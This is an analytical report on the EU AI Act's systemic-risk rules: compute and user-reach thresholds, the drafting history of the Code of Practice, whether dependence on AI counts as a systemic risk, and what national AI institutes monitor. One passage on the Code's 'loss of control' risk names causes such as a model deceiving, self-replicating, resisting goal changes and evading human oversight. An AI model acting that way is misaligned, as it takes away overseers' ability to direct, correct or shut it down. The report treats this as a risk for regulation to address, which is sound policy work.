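The Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so this presumption does not automatically put the model in the systemic-risk category. The annex sets no figure for end-users. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the category and keep it up to date.

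### What a count of users would show

Of the classification criteria, these two come closest to measuring how much Europe relies on a model, but they are difficult to apply. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how the Commission might apply them. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read the model's output or are affected by its decisions, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

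Surveys would not produce this number, because most people don't know which model or version they are using. The study therefore proposes that larger providers report each model's monthly user numbers to the authority, which would add them up. Here "provider" means anyone who makes a model available, including companies that host or build on someone else's model. If an accounting app with 40,000 customers connects to a model, the model's host may count the app as a single user. The authority would get a realistic total only if the app's maker also reported its customers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

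Even an exact count would share the weakness of adoption surveys, which show who uses AI but not who could manage without it.

### An ageing threshold

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's rules but did not change the definition of systemic risk, Articles 51 and 52, or Annex XIII. The consolidated text of 27 July still has the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

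Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. But as of April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected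 tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the computing threshold stays the same. Suppose the most advanced models take 10²⁶ operations to train. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would have used about a ninth as many, yet the law would presume that its capabilities match theirs. As computing gets cheaper, the presumption covers more and more models that are not among the most advanced.

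### The same phrase elsewhere

"Systemic risk" had several meanings before the AI Act added another. Carey (2025) traces three of them in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of the category.

| Where | What is at risk | Where the risk comes from | What triggers legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | The financial system and the economy that relies on it | Failures that spread between connected institutions | Varies by law |
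| OECD report, 2003 | Critical systems such as health, transport and telecommunications | Demographic, environmental, technological and socioeconomic change | None; it is a report |
| Digital Services Act | Fundamental rights, elections, public health and other public interests | The design, operation and use of very large platforms and search engines | An average of 45 million monthly users in the EU |
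| AI Act | The EU market, health, safety, security, rights and society as a whole | The high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |

In finance, systemic risk comes from the connections between institutions. If one bank fails and cannot repay what it borrowed from others, they may fail too, even if each looked sound when examined separately. Carey quotes a definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, who contrast breakdowns in an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". The AI Act also considers whether harm can spread, but the spread has to begin with a model's unusual capabilities, whereas an ordinary loan can start a banking crisis. Someone who knows the phrase from banking might instead expect the Act to address what happens when a thousand organisations share one model.

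The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used the term more broadly in *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century*, to cover risks to the systems a society needs to function. It saw growing connectedness as both helpful and dangerous. Aviation, for example, brings doctors to an epidemic faster but also spreads the disease. Of the four meanings, this one would most easily cover cumulative AI dependence, but the OECD's definition imposes no duties on anyone.

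The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes from the same lawmakers as the AI Act but takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks that their services create, and it defines "very large" by number of users. A platform with 50 million users in the EU is covered and one with a million is not, however advanced their technology. Carey points out that the Digital Services Act never defines systemic risk, though it does list the kinds of harm that platforms have to consider. The EU therefore had a recent model for a duty based on reach when it wrote the AI Act, but it gave reach a secondary role.

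### Carey's critique and the case for a capability trigger

Carey thinks the category mostly reflects lawmakers' uncertainty, because they had to act before anyone knew what harm these models would do. The threshold identifies certain models without naming the harms the law is supposed to prevent, and lawmakers can only set it by reference to models that already exist.

He retells the story of an EU rule on the mesh of fishing nets to show what can go wrong when a law fixes uncertain science in place. The rule protected small fish to preserve stocks. Scientists later questioned it because taking the large fish depleted the gene pool that would produce future large fish.

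His second objection is that the Act leaves it largely to the companies that create systemic risk to decide what counts as one. Providers must evaluate their models and then assess and mitigate the risks, but the details are set out in a voluntary code of practice that they helped write, alongside academics and civil society groups. Carey expects companies to favour risks that engineers can measure over harder questions such as the effect on fundamental rights.

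Carey also objects to the way the Act separates models from AI systems, the finished products that people use. A model does nothing until someone builds it into a system, so any harm occurs there, but the systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider. A system built on the same model may be subject only to transparency duties unless it belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as certain uses in hiring or medical devices. Carey admits that the obvious remedy, imposing duties on everyone who builds on a model, would burden small firms and divide responsibility among them.

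The Digital Omnibus has since narrowed part of this gap. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for supervising AI, sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. One authority can now examine both a company's model and its chatbot. National authorities generally still supervise products that other companies build on the model, and they supervise systems used in critical infrastructure even when one company made both the model and the system. The amendment does not extend the systemic-risk duties to these systems.

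There are still good reasons to use the capability trigger. Developers plan the computation for a training run in advance and can compare it with the legal threshold. User figures exist only after release, which may be too late, because a single user could cause a disaster with a dangerous capability. Röttger and colleagues favour taking reach into account but accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They warn that a trigger based only on reach would cover many more providers and could distract from the gravest risks. The authority would also need staff who understand social effects as well as technical safety.

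A capability trigger also gives the European Commission a specific company to hold responsible, the model's provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require its provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the market. It is unclear whom the Commission would fine if a thousand town halls each let their experienced staff go, because no single company would have created the resulting weakness.

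Carey replies that computation is a poor guide to risk. A model can gain abilities by using more computation when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total. A model below the threshold could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, while one above it might be harmless. Defenders can answer that the Act provides ways to correct such errors, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

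That is a reasonable answer about which models belong in the category, but it doesn't address Carey's complaint about content, which seems to me the stronger part of his critique. A provider can know the exact day its duties begin and still have much freedom to decide which harms to look for.

### Two models that the label would misplace

In a hypothetical case, small businesses and town halls across Europe use a cheap, rather weak AI model for letters, invoices and appointments, and many have since laid off the staff who did this work. Meanwhile, 40 research institutes use an expensive, very powerful model alongside methods they still practise.

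| | Cheap model | Powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Registered business users in the EU | 25,000 | 40 |
| If it stopped working tomorrow | Months of backlog | A few days' inconvenience |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No | Yes |

The powerful model's provider has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. These requirements may be justified, because one of the 40 institutes could misuse the model or lose control of it, but Europe does not meaningfully depend on it.

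The cheap model creates a structural risk but isn't classified as a model with systemic risk. With 25,000 business users, it would count as having a high impact on the market if the Commission considered designating it. But the Commission would have to act itself, and the provider could object that the risk is unrelated to high-impact capabilities, since a dozen other models could write the same letters. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that a biased model, if widely used, can shift what people believe without being especially capable, and they think such risks are "almost certainly materialising right now".

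If three rival models share those 25,000 customers about equally, each has some 8,300 and none reaches 10,000, although just as many organisations have lost the ability to do the work themselves. Because the Act classifies one model at a time, Röttger and colleagues exclude the effects of AI use in general, such as disruption of the labour market, from their study. They also exclude the risk of a particular model in a critical setting such as healthcare, where a few users may matter more than a million elsewhere. An official using the Commission's list to identify the models Europe could not do without might find the one that the 40 institutes use but miss all three that the town halls depend on.

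## Could the AI Act's words "society as a whole" cover dependence on AI?

The phrase could cover part of society's dependence on AI. If an advanced AI model failed and public services stopped because nobody could do the work without it, the disruption would meet most of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The gradual loss of staff and skills beforehand fits the definition much less well. Even on a broad reading, each company would have to assess only its own model, and nobody would have to add up the results.

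### A model that 800 agencies cannot do without

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 public agencies in five EU countries use the same AI model to draft decisions on benefits, building permits and residence. Officials still sign every decision, but the agencies have let so many caseworkers go that they could handle only a tenth of their cases without it. The provider trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Act presumes it belongs in the systemic-risk category. The provider therefore has to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, and the question is whether the agencies' dependence is one of them.

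The Act defines a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and dependence raises the severity. If the agencies make 100,000 decisions a week, for example, there might be a 2% chance each year of losing the model for a week. While staff can still make 80,000 decisions a week without the model, an outage delays 20,000, so the expected number of delayed decisions is 0.02 × 20,000 = 400 a year. Once staff can make only 10,000 without it, an outage delays 90,000, and the expected number is 0.02 × 90,000 = 1,800 a year. The risk has more than quadrupled, even though the model is as reliable as before.

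The provider could object that the agencies caused this increase by cutting staff, but that would not put the risk outside the Act. Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for these models, covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's use as well as from its development.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is a harder condition to meet. The argument for coverage is that a risk is specific to a capability if it arises through that capability. The agencies gave up their caseworkers only because the model drafted decisions well enough to replace them. With a weaker model, they would have had to keep people who could write a decision from scratch.

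But "specific" usually means belonging to one thing and not to others. The French and German versions of the Act, which have equal legal force, use the equivalent words *spécifique* and *spezifisch*. Organisations also come to depend on ordinary technology such as email, which few agencies could work without for long. If a dozen cheaper models could draft the same decisions, it is hard to call the dependence specific to the most advanced models.

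This condition also becomes harder to meet over time, because a capability is high-impact only while it matches the best available. Drafting a sound permit decision might be a frontier capability when the agencies adopt the model but a routine one three years later. The risk could then fall outside the legal definition around the time the last experienced caseworkers retire.

The remaining conditions are easier to meet, at least for an outage. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Public administration is not a market, but builders cannot start work without permits, and employers cannot hire people who are waiting for residence papers. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, and an outage or a repeated drafting error would reach all 800 agencies through the products built on the model. The loss of skills does not spread this way, because each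 agency decides separately to cut staff.

### Recital 110 and the purpose of the Act

The EU's Court of Justice interprets a law by its wording, context and purpose, and tends to avoid readings that leave some words without effect. The phrase "the society as a whole" ends a list that already includes public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, so it should cover some harms that the other items do not.

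The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* gives a non-exhaustive list of examples of systemic risks. The most useful one here is "disruptions of critical sectors". The Act does not define critical sectors, but it takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from an EU directive whose sectors include central government administration. If the 800 agencies stopped work, this would probably count as such a disruption, at least for those belonging to central government. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction across "an entire domain activity", which describes an outage reasonably well but is a poor description of ten years in which agencies stop training caseworkers.

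The recital's reference to democratic processes is less helpful. If a parliament changes the rules on housing benefit, the agencies depend on the model to apply the new rules correctly and have too few caseworkers to notice if it does not. That weakens democratic control over the administration. But elections and parliamentary votes still work as before, and a court might limit "democratic processes" to interference with those.

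According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and its level of autonomy also influences them. Each additional agency that adopts the model therefore increases any systemic risk, though this does not establish that such a risk exists. The provider could point out that the model's autonomy is limited because an official signs every decision. If officials sign nearly all drafts unread, the model has more autonomy in practice than on paper. But the recital lists autonomy alongside technical features such as access to tools, so it probably means the model's ability to act on its own.

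The Act's purpose also supports both sides. Article 1 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. It also aims to improve the internal market and support innovation, and a provider would cite those aims to oppose an open-ended duty to study how its customers organise their work.

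The provider has a better argument from context. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Those rules require human oversight, so lawmakers arguably used them to address agencies' reliance on AI. But officials who can reject a bad draft may still be unable to write one themselves, and the rules do not require agencies to keep enough staff to do the work without the system.

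### What the Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is the most detailed official guidance on which risks to assess. The chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that does not sign it still has the duties in Article 55 but must show compliance in some other way.

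Appendix 1 of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

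Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates based on five types of risk, including "risks to society as a whole". They must draw on a set of examples, which includes risks to critical sectors, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. They then analyse each candidate's nature and sources and decide which are systemic risks.

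The provider in the hypothetical case would therefore have to consider whether its model endangers a critical sector. But the Code repeats the Act's condition that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could add the agencies' reliance to its list of risks, then remove it because less capable models could cause the same problem. The provider must describe how it identified risks in its report to the AI Office, so the Office could at least question that decision.

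Of the three concerns closest to cumulative dependence, the appendix lists only concentration of power as a risk to consider. Overreliance does not appear. The appendix lists human oversight as a source of risk, in the form of the "level of human oversight" over a model and the model's ability to evade it.

The definition of loss of control seems to fit dependence on AI only in part. Governments that cannot switch off a model without stopping their own services have, in a practical sense, lost the ability to shut it down. But the causes that Samwald and colleagues suggest are mostly features of the model, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. An agency that could switch off its model, but only by stopping its own services, is in a different position from one whose model resists being switched off.

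The Code still gives a provider plenty of grounds for assessing dependence if it wants to. Signatories recognise that they should take current adoption rates into account when identifying risks. The appendix treats a risk as more serious if it grows with a model's reach or is hard to reverse, and it lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the sources of risk. But these provisions do not require a provider to assess dependence if it sees no systemic risk in its customers' reliance.

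### How reliance dropped out of the drafts

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, did mention the problem. It had six categories of systemic risk: the four in the final Code, large-scale discrimination, and the use of AI to automate AI research. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the persuasion and manipulation category in that draft included the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which is one possible effect of many people using the same model.

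In its comments *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, argued that this draft almost entirely missed the main source of systemic harm. It expected the greater danger to come from careless commercial deployment on a huge scale as general-purpose AI becomes a universal digital infrastructure. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the 2024 one that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike.

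Hugging Face also interpreted "high-impact capabilities" to include systems marketed as able to summarise a person's history and legal situation well enough to assign unemployment benefits. That reading would help the case for coverage, and the 800 agencies would fit it almost exactly. But the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and a company's marketing does not affect that comparison.

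The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) then asked signatories to consider the risk that one failure could bring down a whole system because everyone in it relies on the same few models. This is correlated reliance, though the draft used a different name. The draft also mentioned large-scale negative effects on human agency. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped both, and neither came back.

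| | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of risks outside the compulsory list | Signatories commit to considering them | For "potential consideration" | Signatories must draw on the examples |
| Reliance on a small number of models | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Effects on human agency | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Named as an example |
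| "Loss of human oversight" | A compulsory risk, mainly about autonomous AI | Renamed "loss of control" | "Loss of control" |

The third draft explained that its compulsory list was shorter because it concentrated on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. It described some of the risks it removed as serious but better handled by other laws or other parts of the AI Act. It gave no separate reason for removing reliance on a few models from the list. A monitor would want to know how many business users and end-users a model has, but the draft also dropped a commitment to document these numbers, because the Act does not require it and providers of proprietary models probably record them anyway.

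In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that the drafters had confused the capabilities that bring a model into the systemic-risk category with the risks its provider must then assess. Once a model is in that category, they wrote, its provider must assess any systemic risk it may pose, including risks to society as a whole.

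Their letter does not discuss dependence, but its argument would apply there too. The letter carries political weight because it comes from people who negotiated the law, though its legal weight is more doubtful. It quotes the part of the definition about health, safety and society but omits the earlier words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words describe the risk itself, so they cannot concern only which models belong in the category. A court would also give more weight to the Act's text and the negotiating records than to a letter written nine months after the Act was adopted.

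CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter by campaign groups and academics, also rejected the idea that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities. It warned that the draft replaced a duty to investigate risks with an optional selection of them. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed the drafters' claim that other laws would cover the risks they had made optional.

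On the other side, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that parts of the draft went beyond the Act and would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

The final Code partly accommodated the first group by requiring signatories to draw on the wider examples, including concentration of power, when they compile their lists. But it kept the four compulsory risks from the third draft and the condition about high-impact capabilities.

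### How researchers read the same words

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* but interpreted it more broadly, taking it to mean large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. They searched academic databases for work on AI and large-scale harm, selected 86 of the 1,781 documents they found, and sorted what these described into 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

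Their 50 sources include most of the components of cumulative dependence:

- "algorithmic monoculture", where a few dominant models leave little variety and any failure has wider effects
- dependency on particular providers, with no alternatives available
- the choice to rely heavily on AI in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare
- the replacement of people in roles they used to fill
- people's shrinking ability to oversee decisions and intervene

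Uuk and colleagues list 13 categories of risk, including economic disruption, concentration of power, and possibly irreversible changes to society. They also conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden accidents. If the Act covers such risks, a slow loss of skills across hundreds of agencies should count.

The taxonomy is good evidence that the words can have a broad meaning, but weaker evidence that the lawmakers intended one. The search terms included "structural risk" and "societal impact", so the search was bound to find work on harms much wider than the Act's definition. Uuk and colleagues did not check whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, the most difficult condition here. They also class dependence as a source of risk, not as one of the 13 risks. A provider could accept that classification and still argue that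 it must assess only the harms that dependence makes worse.

### What a court or the Commission would have to decide

The case for coverage is strongest when it combines the Act's wording with its structure. Article 51 allows the Commission to put a model in the systemic-risk category because its *impact* is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. If only risks unique to the most advanced capabilities counted, the provider of such a model might have no systemic risks to assess, and designating it would achieve little. The Court usually prefers readings that give a law practical effect, which favours the looser meaning of "specific to", under which the risk only has to arise through what the model can do. Recital 110's references to critical sectors and reach, and Article 55's reference to use, add to the case.

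The case against coverage relies on the plain meaning of "specific" and on fairness to companies. A provider that fails in its duties faces fines, so it needs to know those duties in advance. It can test whether its model helps people make weapons, but it cannot see how many caseworkers an agency in another country has dismissed and has no authority to stop the dismissals. On this view, lawmakers who wanted companies to answer for society's reliance on AI would have said so explicitly.

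A court would probably distinguish between an advanced model that fails and one that works well. It could accept that a widespread breakdown of public services after a failure is a systemic risk, and treat the agencies' dependence as making it more severe. It would be less likely to hold that lost skills are a systemic risk while the model works well. On that reading, the provider would have to consider dependence, but only when assessing how the model might fail.

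A ruling or a guideline would have to settle at least four points:

1. Does a risk have to be unique to the most advanced models, or is it enough that their capabilities brought it about?
2. If the capabilities become commonplace later, does the risk still count?
3. Is the loss of people's ability to do the work a negative effect on society in itself, or only once a failure exposes it?
4. How far does a provider have to investigate and reduce a risk that its customers created by cutting staff?

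The Commission could answer these questions without waiting for a court. In a note in the second draft of the Code, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign it, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. Such guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice, but companies would usually follow them. Lawmakers could also have settled the matter in the Digital Omnibus of 2026, but did not change the definition.

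A court may not consider this question soon. It would most likely arise if the Commission took action against a provider for ignoring dependence and the provider challenged the decision. Providers have little reason to raise the issue themselves, because they benefit financially when customers cannot leave.

### If dependence counted, who would add it up?

A broad interpretation would give each provider a duty to assess dependence on its own model, but it would not produce a measure of society's total dependence on AI. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. "Union level" describes the scale of the risk. Under the Code, each signatory assesses the risks from its own model.

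Separate assessments can each be correct and still mislead when added together. Suppose three providers, A, B and C, each serve 300 agencies and each have the computing capacity to take on 100 more at short notice. A calculates that if its model failed, 200 of its customers could move to B and C, leaving 100 stranded. B calculates the same for its own customers. Adding the two reports suggests that 200 agencies would be stranded if both models failed. But if A and B fail together because they share a data centre, 600 agencies compete for C's 100 places, and 500 are stranded. The sum is too low because both providers counted C's 100 places, and each also counted places at the other.

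The Code's remedies also suit dependence poorly. A signatory that finds a systemic risk unacceptable can, among other options, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This makes sense for a dangerous capability, but withdrawing a model that people depend on would cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A provider could instead give long notice before retiring a model, or help customers practise working without it. It would have to do this once the model has many users, but the Code concentrates its full assessment before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

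The AI Office would at least receive useful material, because signatories must report how people have used each model and how they expect people to use it. Officials could compare these reports to look for sectors that rely on several models with a common weakness, but the Code does not require them to. The reports also leave out models below the systemic-risk category, even if many town halls use them, and providers mostly do not know whether their customers could still work without AI.

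The Act's scientific panel could draw attention to a particular model. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate. This could work well for the 800 agencies, because the panel could name one model and describe the disruption, but it would work badly if the agencies were spread over nine models, none of which posed a notable risk alone. The panel is also not required to send alerts, and each alert is a warning about one model at one time, not a regular measurement.

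The Commission's reviews of the Act are broader. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need changing. The criteria for adding a high-risk use include how far people depend on a system's outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out of it. This criterion protects a benefit claimant whose application goes through an AI system, but it does not address whether the benefits agency could manage without the system.

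Article 112 also requires wider reports, some by August 2028 and a general evaluation of the Act by August 2029, with further reports every four years. The Commission could include a chapter on dependence in any of these, and national authorities must give it information on request. But the reviews assess whether the law works, and a society can become more dependent on AI while every company obeys the law. Four years is also a long gap, since the official surveys show that the share of firms using AI can more than double in that time. The 2029 evaluation must consider whether the EU needs a new agency to correct shortcomings in enforcement. It would address the lack of anyone measuring society's total reliance on AI only if the Commission regarded that as a shortcoming.

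## Do national AI offices and safety institutes have this task?

No government AI body has the full task of monitoring society's dependence on AI. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest. One of its teams monitors how people and organisations use the most advanced models, and lists "critical overreliance" among its priorities. But the institute cannot compel anyone to give it information, and no law obliges it to continue this monitoring.

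| Body | Created by | Task closest to monitoring dependence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Commission decision, later confirmed in the AI Act | Monitor AI markets and unforeseen risks from models | Dependence is not a named subject; no duty to report on it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Monitor the use of frontier AI, including overreliance | No power to obtain data; no lasting duty |
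| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Assess the adoption of foreign AI systems | Concerned with security and rivals |
| US Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement | Report on AI's risks and opportunities | No stated powers; one report |
| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Plan AI policy, informed by research on trends in AI use | Aims mainly to promote AI; no penalties |
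| South Korea's national AI committee | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Decide on a plan that covers AI's effects on society | A policy plan, not a measurement |

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, not a separate agency. Its founding text, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), gives it two tasks that could extend to dependence on AI.

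Article 2 requires the Office to "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies". This duty covers every sector, and officials could use it to find out how many hospitals or banks buy products that run on the same model. It is less suited to finding out which of them could manage without those products, because market data do not show that.

Article 3 adds the task of "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks stemming from general-purpose AI models", partly by responding to alerts from the Act's scientific panel. Overreliance is hardly unforeseen, since a draft of the Code of Practice named reliance on a few models as a risk. But "unforeseen" may only mean not anticipated by the existing rules, in which case dependence could qualify. The risk must still stem from models, however, and a provider could again object that its customers created the problem by cutting staff.

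The Office also has to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. Officials who measure their success by uptake have little reason to ask whether uptake has gone too far, though one body can both promote a technology and monitor its dangers. The Commission also didn't set aside money for market monitoring. It staffed the Office by redeploying people and administrative funds, and pays for its operations from the AI part of Digital Europe, an existing programme.

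The AI Act later gave the Office a firmer basis. Under Article 64, as reproduced on the unofficial legal website SpringLex, the Commission builds up its expertise in AI through the Office, and member states must facilitate the Office's work. The Act also lets the Office demand information from model providers.

The AI Office falls short mainly in what its mandate covers, and secondly in its duty to report. Its founding decision requires reports related to the AI Act, but sets no timetable for reporting on markets and does not require the Office to publish its findings. The European Commission's public examples of systemic risk match the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must assess.

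### The UK institute's mandate

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, within its department for science and technology and without an Act of Parliament, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, lists societal resilience as a new activity for that year. The institute planned to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, and to model how large-scale risks develop. Its list of those risks starts with "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" and includes changes in the labour market and AI built into critical infrastructure.

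The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, from summer 2025, describes the Societal Resilience Team's task as "monitoring the deployment of frontier AI systems in different settings" and giving the government risk assessments. The team's four chosen priorities are critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. It defines critical overreliance as depending too much on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications, which could lead to accidents or widespread failures. The team plans to map which sectors and users rely on AI for which tasks, including uses that employers have not approved, and to develop indicators of how the risks change.

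The UK AI Security Institute has a list of research questions that is close to a work plan for a monitor of cumulative dependence. In it, the institute defines "systemic overreliance" to include organisations that are "unprepared for scenarios where AI systems suddenly become unavailable". It also asks how much reliance is acceptable, given how critical the task is and whether another model could take over.

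The institute's mandate is still too narrow to cover society's cumulative dependence on AI. It concerns frontier AI, the most advanced models, and leaves out the cheap ones that town halls may rely on. The resilience team also selects harms that it believes it can track and mitigate, and the institute says its list of risk areas may change. Ministers can also change the institute's direction. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and they could close the resilience team without asking Parliament.

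Most of what a proper assessment would need is still at the research stage. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)*, a workshop paper with a contributor from the institute, proposes using indicators to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI. To apply this method, someone would still have to collect the figures for each country every year.

The UK AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on AI safety, security and resilience, chosen from 82 shortlisted applications. By February 2026 a separate programme for research on AI alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, had raised £27 million from the institute and its partners.

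### What the institute has measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the most direct evidence of dependence from any of these bodies, although it concerns emotional dependence. In a survey of 2,028 people, selected to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. These figures measure use, and even people who use AI this way every day may not be dependent on it.

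The institute then looked at what happened when a chatbot stopped working, using a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an AI companion service. The forum had about 2.5 million users and normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, that rose to roughly 1,000. Many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities.

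An outage is a good test because it shows how people cope without the system. But part of the surge in posts probably came from users checking whether the fault was at their end. Even 1,000 posts an hour would come from at most one member in 2,500, and members who closed the app and did something else would not appear in the posts. The study therefore shows that some users suffer when the service fails, but not how many.

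The same method would work for organisations. After the outages of 3 September 2026, a monitor could have compared that day's backlog at hospitals and benefits agencies with an ordinary day's. It would have needed their internal records, which the UK institute has no power to demand.

The institute's main study of delegation is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents act on the world through tools, such as programs that let them send emails or make payments. Most large developers support a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and programmers publish many of these tools openly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 of them, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorts them by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or change something. Download figures were available for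 42,498 of the tools.

Tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Stein judged the stakes by matching the tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US database that rates the consequences of decisions in each job. Most of the tools that change something support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but finance is an exception. According to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, the number of tool packages that can execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The institute worked on the project with the Bank of England.

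The method requires few resources and can show early what people are about to delegate. For example, an unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their own products. But Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. A company that installs a payment tool once and runs a million transactions through it may count as one download, while a test server that reinstalls the tool every night counts as 365 a year. The data also omit tools that companies build but never publish.

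Stein calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical" and writes that they "have not yet materialised". In early 2026, that may have been true of sudden failures, such as a bank run caused by many agents withdrawing money at once. The claim is less well supported for a gradual loss of skills, because a count of tools does not measure whether people could still do the work.

Few of the UK AI Security Institute's other publications deal with dependence on AI. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists about 40 posts from February to October 2026, mostly on cyberattacks, biology, model behaviour and testing methods. Only two measured AI's use or effects in ordinary work: the study of agent tools, and a productivity pilot with the government's new Future of Work Unit. A partnership with Microsoft, announced in May, includes research on societal resilience. The institute does not publish all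 its work, so the government may know more than the list shows, but the institute gives the public no regular measure of overreliance.

### Two American bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national security risks, especially those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

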